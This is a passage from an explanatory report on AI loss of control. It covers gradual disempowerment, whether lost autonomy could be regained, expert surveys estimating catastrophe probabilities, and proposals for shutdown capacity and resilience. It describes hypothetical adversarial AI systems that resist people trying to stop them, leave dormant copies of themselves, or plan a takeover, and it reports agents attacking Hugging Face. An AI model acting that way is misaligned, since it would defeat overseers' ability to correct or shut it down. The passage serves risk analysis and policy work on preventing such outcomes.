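People who worry about passive loss of control often cite findings like these to argue that a whole society could become unable to oversee its machines. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this might happen. People's decision-making skills could decline until they can't supervise AI in critical sectors, or many small losses of autonomy in the economy and politics could add up until they pass some threshold. Bengio and colleagues call both possibilities "highly speculative" and say that researchers have no methods for detecting such combined effects.

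Harms to individuals can partly cancel out when they push in different directions, as when voters use assistants with different slants. If the voters all use the same assistant, the effects accumulate. In the social media experiment, the favourable assistant raised the share of people with a positive view by ten percentage points. If a third of a country's voters used an assistant like that, and the effect lasted until polling day, the national share would rise by about three points, enough to decide a close referendum. But both conditions are untested, and voters also hear from friends, newspapers and the other side.

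Institutions can also make up for individual weakness. Courts have appeals and hospitals ask for second opinions because any one person may be wrong. These checks work less well when, for example, the judge and the appeal court consult the same model. Concentration in the AI market may therefore matter more to a society than how much any one person relies on a chatbot.

Conversely, an institution can lose control even though its members are as sharp as ever. Officials who could spot a bad recommendation in ten minutes will miss it if they have only twenty seconds, and no test of their reasoning would reveal the problem. Research on individuals could therefore make the danger to society look larger or smaller than it is.

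There is enough evidence to take passive loss of control seriously where people already approve many decisions made by machines, such as in benefits offices and military targeting cells, but not yet enough to forecast it for whole countries. To make such a forecast, researchers would have to follow some of those offices for years and record how often staff overruled the software and how often they were right to.

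## Whether lost autonomy could be regained, and how likely a permanent loss is

Officials who have stopped checking a machine's recommendations can start again, as long as they still know how and have the authority. Whole countries have recovered from greater losses of autonomy. Spain lost its democracy in the civil war that ended in 1939 and held free elections again in 1977, though Spaniards who died in between never regained their political freedom.

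A permanent loss is one that no later generation can undo. This is a claim about every future year, so it is much harder to support than a claim that the loss would be long or terrible. A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year has only about a 13% chance of lasting a century. To have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, its chance of falling each year would have to be about 1 in 14,000.

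### The condition for permanence

Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if humanity has lost both meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it. On their account, a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would not count as existential if the survivors could rebuild a viable civilisation and still run it.

People who lose influence gradually, without any disaster, can stop the loss from becoming permanent if they keep decision rights that work in practice, have something to replace the AI with, or have institutions that can change the arrangement. The council whose benefits agent only the supplier could alter had lost its decision rights in practice and had no caseworkers to replace the agent. But the loss wasn't permanent, because a national parliament could still have passed a law ending such contracts.

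Whether a loss of autonomy counts as permanent depends heavily on what counts as a "realistic" way to reverse it. A plan that needs every government to act together within a week is possible in theory, but few people would rely on it. Permanence also has to be inferred from the apparent lack of a remedy, and people often fail to foresee remedies. In 1985, hardly any experts expected the Soviet Union to dissolve within seven years. This is a reason to distrust anyone who is sure that lost autonomy could never be regained, but it doesn't justify assuming that a remedy will be found.

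Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the capacity to prevent a catastrophe from the capacity to recover from one, but they warn that both may depend on the same institutions and infrastructure. For example, if a ministry's only instructions for paying pensions by hand were stored in the system it wanted to switch off, it would lose control and the means of recovery at once.

### What could block recovery, and what could allow it

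The evidence that AI erodes people's skills is still thin, but lost skills have delayed institutions before. In the 2000s, American engineers who wanted to refurbish old nuclear warheads found that nobody could make one of the materials, code-named Fogbank. The government had kept few records of how it was made in the 1980s, and nearly all the people who had made it had left. Engineers learned to make it again, but this delayed the work by years and cost tens of millions of dollars. Lost skills usually make recovery slow, and a delay that is tolerable for a warhead would not be tolerable for a water supply.

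Spare human capacity shortens the time it takes to regain autonomy. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed lessons in navigating by the stars as a backup for satellite navigation. Such capacity costs money every year and looks wasteful until somebody needs it, so organisations under competitive pressure tend to cut it early.

Whether people can shut down an AI system also depends on having enough backup capacity to last until they can take over its work. Suppose a water company runs on AI and needs three weeks to assemble enough people to work the pumps by hand. If a basic backup can keep water flowing for 30 days, shutting down the AI is expensive and inconvenient. If the backup lasts ten days, the city goes eleven days without water, and no government would choose that unless the alternative was worse. A system that "cannot be switched off" may therefore have a working off switch that people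 won't use because the shutdown would do too much harm.

Concentrated force is a harder obstacle, because the people who hold it don't want anyone else to regain autonomy. Cambodians had almost no means of removing the Khmer Rouge, who were responsible for well over a million deaths between 1975 and 1979. Vietnam's army drove them from power in about two weeks. Rival powers can therefore end a tyranny that its subjects cannot, but they may not restore self-government. Vietnam occupied Cambodia for the next decade. If a single group ruled the whole world, no outside power could intervene. A group that ruled one country with machines might also be too strong for its neighbours to defeat.

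Laws can help people take back authority they have given to AI systems, as long as someone still enforces the laws. A legislature could put an expiry date on every transfer of authority, so that people who want an AI system to keep it, rather than those who want it back, would have to win a vote. The legislature could also require suppliers to hand over records and instructions when a contract ends.

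Even a country that can take decisions back from AI may not dare to if its rivals keep relying on it. States have sometimes given up weapons together. In 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its chemical weapons, which completed the destruction of all declared stockpiles worldwide. But chemical weapons gave modern armies little advantage, and inspectors could count the shells. An AI system that directs air defences may give a large advantage, and a government that deleted it could restore it from a copy in minutes.

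### When recovery is extremely costly and when it is impossible

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, bases a plan on the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control, which distinguishes between recovery that is extremely costly and recovery that is impossible. When recovery is still possible, governments need to know how to contain the AI system, remove the threat and rebuild. When it is not, no plan for afterwards would help, so all the effort has to go into prevention. A permanent loss of control need not kill anyone, but people would be stuck with the result indefinitely.

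Gruetzemacher divides the costly cases into adversarial ones, in which an AI system works against the people trying to stop it, and accidental ones, which arise from interactions among many systems and institutions. For an adversarial system, he proposes that authorities first isolate it, then cut networks and deny it computing power, and in the worst case shut down the electricity supply, accepting catastrophic damage to avoid something worse. They would then have to find and remove the threat before restoring anything, because the system might have left dormant copies of itself on other machines.

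These measures would harm people so much because people and AI systems depend on much of the same infrastructure. He lists five things an AI system would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, production and power. People would also suffer if they lost most of these.

For accidental cases, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like the ones that halt stock trading. These suit fast failures, such as AI agents draining a market of money before anyone can react, because breaking the connection between the agents stops the trouble. They are poorly suited to slow failures such as gradual disempowerment, which he also counts as accidental and which includes cases where people have lost survival skills or can no longer agree to switch the systems off. A trading halt works because traders still know how to trade when the market reopens. Switching off an AI system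 doesn't restore lost skills, and a switch doesn't help a society that can't agree to use it. In such cases, recovery could go from difficult to impossible over many years without anyone noticing when.

He also argues that a recovery should be judged by whether it preserves humanity's choices and the continuity of government, as well as by its speed. For example, an emergency regime might restore electricity in a week and then refuse to hold elections.

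### What 272 experts expected by 2030

Most estimates of how likely these outcomes are don't cover whether they would be permanent. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

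The experts considered 24 risks, including "loss of human agency and autonomy", but rated the severity of only those they said they knew about. For each of these, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations carry on as they are, with no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers deliberately kept these descriptions short, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

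The definitions MIT FutureTech gave the panel list ten forms of catastrophic harm, including more than a million deaths, a financial loss of at least $100 billion, a total surveillance state, and global democratic collapse or "authoritarian lock-in". If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the most severe one counted. A $100 billion loss that killed nobody would therefore be catastrophic, even if the economy recovered within a year. The loss wouldn't have to happen all at once either. One participant wrote that financial scams using AI already exceed "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year", a figure apparently reached by spreading $100 billion over five years.

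Using this definition, the panel estimated an 18% chance that power centralisation would cause a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual, and an 11% chance with mitigations. Its estimates for misalignment were about 17% and 9%. With mitigations, all 24 risks stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%. Loss of human agency and overreliance on AI were not among those five, so their estimates were between 5% and 10%.

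Small differences between these figures mean little. The 18% estimate for power centralisation under business as usual has a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 25%. That category also covers the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so 18% is not the probability of a dictatorship.

The figures for loss of agency may also be too low because none of the ten forms of harm is a loss of autonomy or skill. Participants had to count such a loss as another kind of harm, such as damage to civil rights or democracy. Overreliance ranked 20th by severity but eighth when participants chose the three risks that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that participants may have been weighing concerns the severity scale doesn't fully capture.

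The five-year limit also matters. One participant expected people to depend so heavily on millions of interacting agents that they could not simply turn the agents off. This participant thought the danger would be neglected and that the only chances to avoid the worst outcomes might come in the next five years. Someone who believes this could give a low probability of catastrophe by 2030 and a high one for 2060. Another participant put the chance of catastrophe from loss of agency at 10%, or 5% with mitigations, and cited gradual disempowerment as a reason.

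The panel was probably more worried than AI experts in general. Some members had put themselves forward, and people who specialise in AI risks presumably tend to consider those risks serious. Of the 826 invitees whom the researchers could track, 163 took part.

### Forecasters and AI researchers

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, superforecasters and subject experts debated threats to humanity and estimated how likely they were. An event counted as a catastrophe only if it killed more than a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters.

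In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI authors on the future of AI*. They asked some participants how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no time limit, and the median answer was 5%. They asked others how likely the same outcome was to result from people being unable to control AI, and the median was 10%. These answers can't both be right, since losing control of AI is only one way the outcome could happen. Mentioning a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

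| Who made the estimate | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi panel | Catastrophic harm from misaligned AI, which could be a $100 billion loss | 2025 to 2030 | About 17%, or 9% with mitigations |
| Forecasting tournament | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity | By 2030 | 0.01% to 0.35% |
| Forecasting tournament | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% (superforecasters), 3% (AI specialists) |
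| AI researchers | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | No limit | 5% |
| Carlsmith | Power-seeking AI permanently disempowers nearly everyone | By 2070 | More than 10% |
| nonplus | Fewer than 25 people control the future, if obedient superintelligence arrives this century | No limit | 23% |
| MIRI's leaders | Extinction, unless governments intervene forcefully | No limit | Above 90% |

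### Why the numbers can't be compared or added

The Delphi panel's 17% is about 50 times the tournament's highest figure for 2030, but the two groups may not disagree, because the tournament's threshold was 800 times as many deaths and excluded purely financial disasters. Some of the difference probably does reflect disagreement, since experts on a danger tend to give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but for an estimate of 17%, that range runs from under 2% to 100%.

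The Delphi figures also can't be added together to get the chance of at least one catastrophe. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe under business as usual, which would add up to at least 180%. If each of the 18 had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, if they were independent, and 10% if they always happened together. The panel did not estimate this combined chance. Many of the risks overlap. For example, a president who used AI to abolish elections could count under power centralisation, governance failure and loss of agency. Different experts also rated different risks, and the number rating each one ranged from 34 to 163.

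Nor do the Delphi figures show how likely a permanent loss is. For a loss that begins with a catastrophe, the calculation would be:

P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × P(no recovery, given the catastrophe)

The panel estimated only the chance of a catastrophe, not the chance that one would be irreversible. If the chance of a catastrophe is 17% and one in a hundred such catastrophes is irreversible, the chance of a permanent loss is 0.17%. If one in three is irreversible, it is nearly 6%. Panelists who agreed on the chance of a catastrophe could therefore still disagree widely about the chance of a permanent loss. A gradual loss without any catastrophe would need a separate estimate.

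All the Delphi answers also predate the incidents of 2026. The last round ended about eight months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and most of a year before Meta and OpenAI launched their personal agents. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the study a week after news of the attack broke and said it added to the debate. Knowing about the attack might well have raised the panel's estimates for misalignment. But Kapoor and Narayanan took the same incidents as support for their view that failures will become visible while still fairly harmless, so some participants might have been less worried.

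Estimates this uncertain can still justify precautions. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under most established risk-management frameworks. It cites two such frameworks, both for American dams. Engineers can estimate how often dams fail from a long record of failures, but no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes, so the comparison makes the 10% estimate seem more reliable than it is. Even so, a 1% chance of a million deaths over the same period would be alarming.

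### Proposals to keep recovery possible

Some proposals aim to make recovering autonomy possible, though with very heavy losses, in cases where it would otherwise be impossible. Gruetzemacher wants energy systems that people can shut down quickly by physical means, and autonomous machines whose hardware requires cryptographic authorisation. He would rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligent system could not get around. The physical limits look safer, because most cryptography depends on mathematical problems that are believed, but not proven, to be hard.

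He also wants more resilient supplies of food, medicine and electricity. Leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown if they knew the population could survive it, and an AI system planning a takeover would have more reason to doubt it would succeed. He considers all this politically easier than slowing AI development. The supplies would also be useful in a flood or a war, so they would not be wasted if the danger from AI turned out to be small.

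On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a statement his office titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British law.

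Governments have yet to negotiate the compact, and the principle leaves much undefined. They would have to specify which humans must keep control, because a dictator whose machines obey every order is a human in control of AI. They would also have to define control, because an official who has twenty seconds to approve each recommendation could satisfy a rule that requires human approval.

A government could sincerely promise always to keep control of AI, yet make lost control harder to regain by letting the last people who could do the work themselves retire. A stricter agreement might require each country to run its payments, power grid and courts without AI for a few days every year and publish the results. Governments might well refuse, since a failed drill would show their rivals where they were weak.
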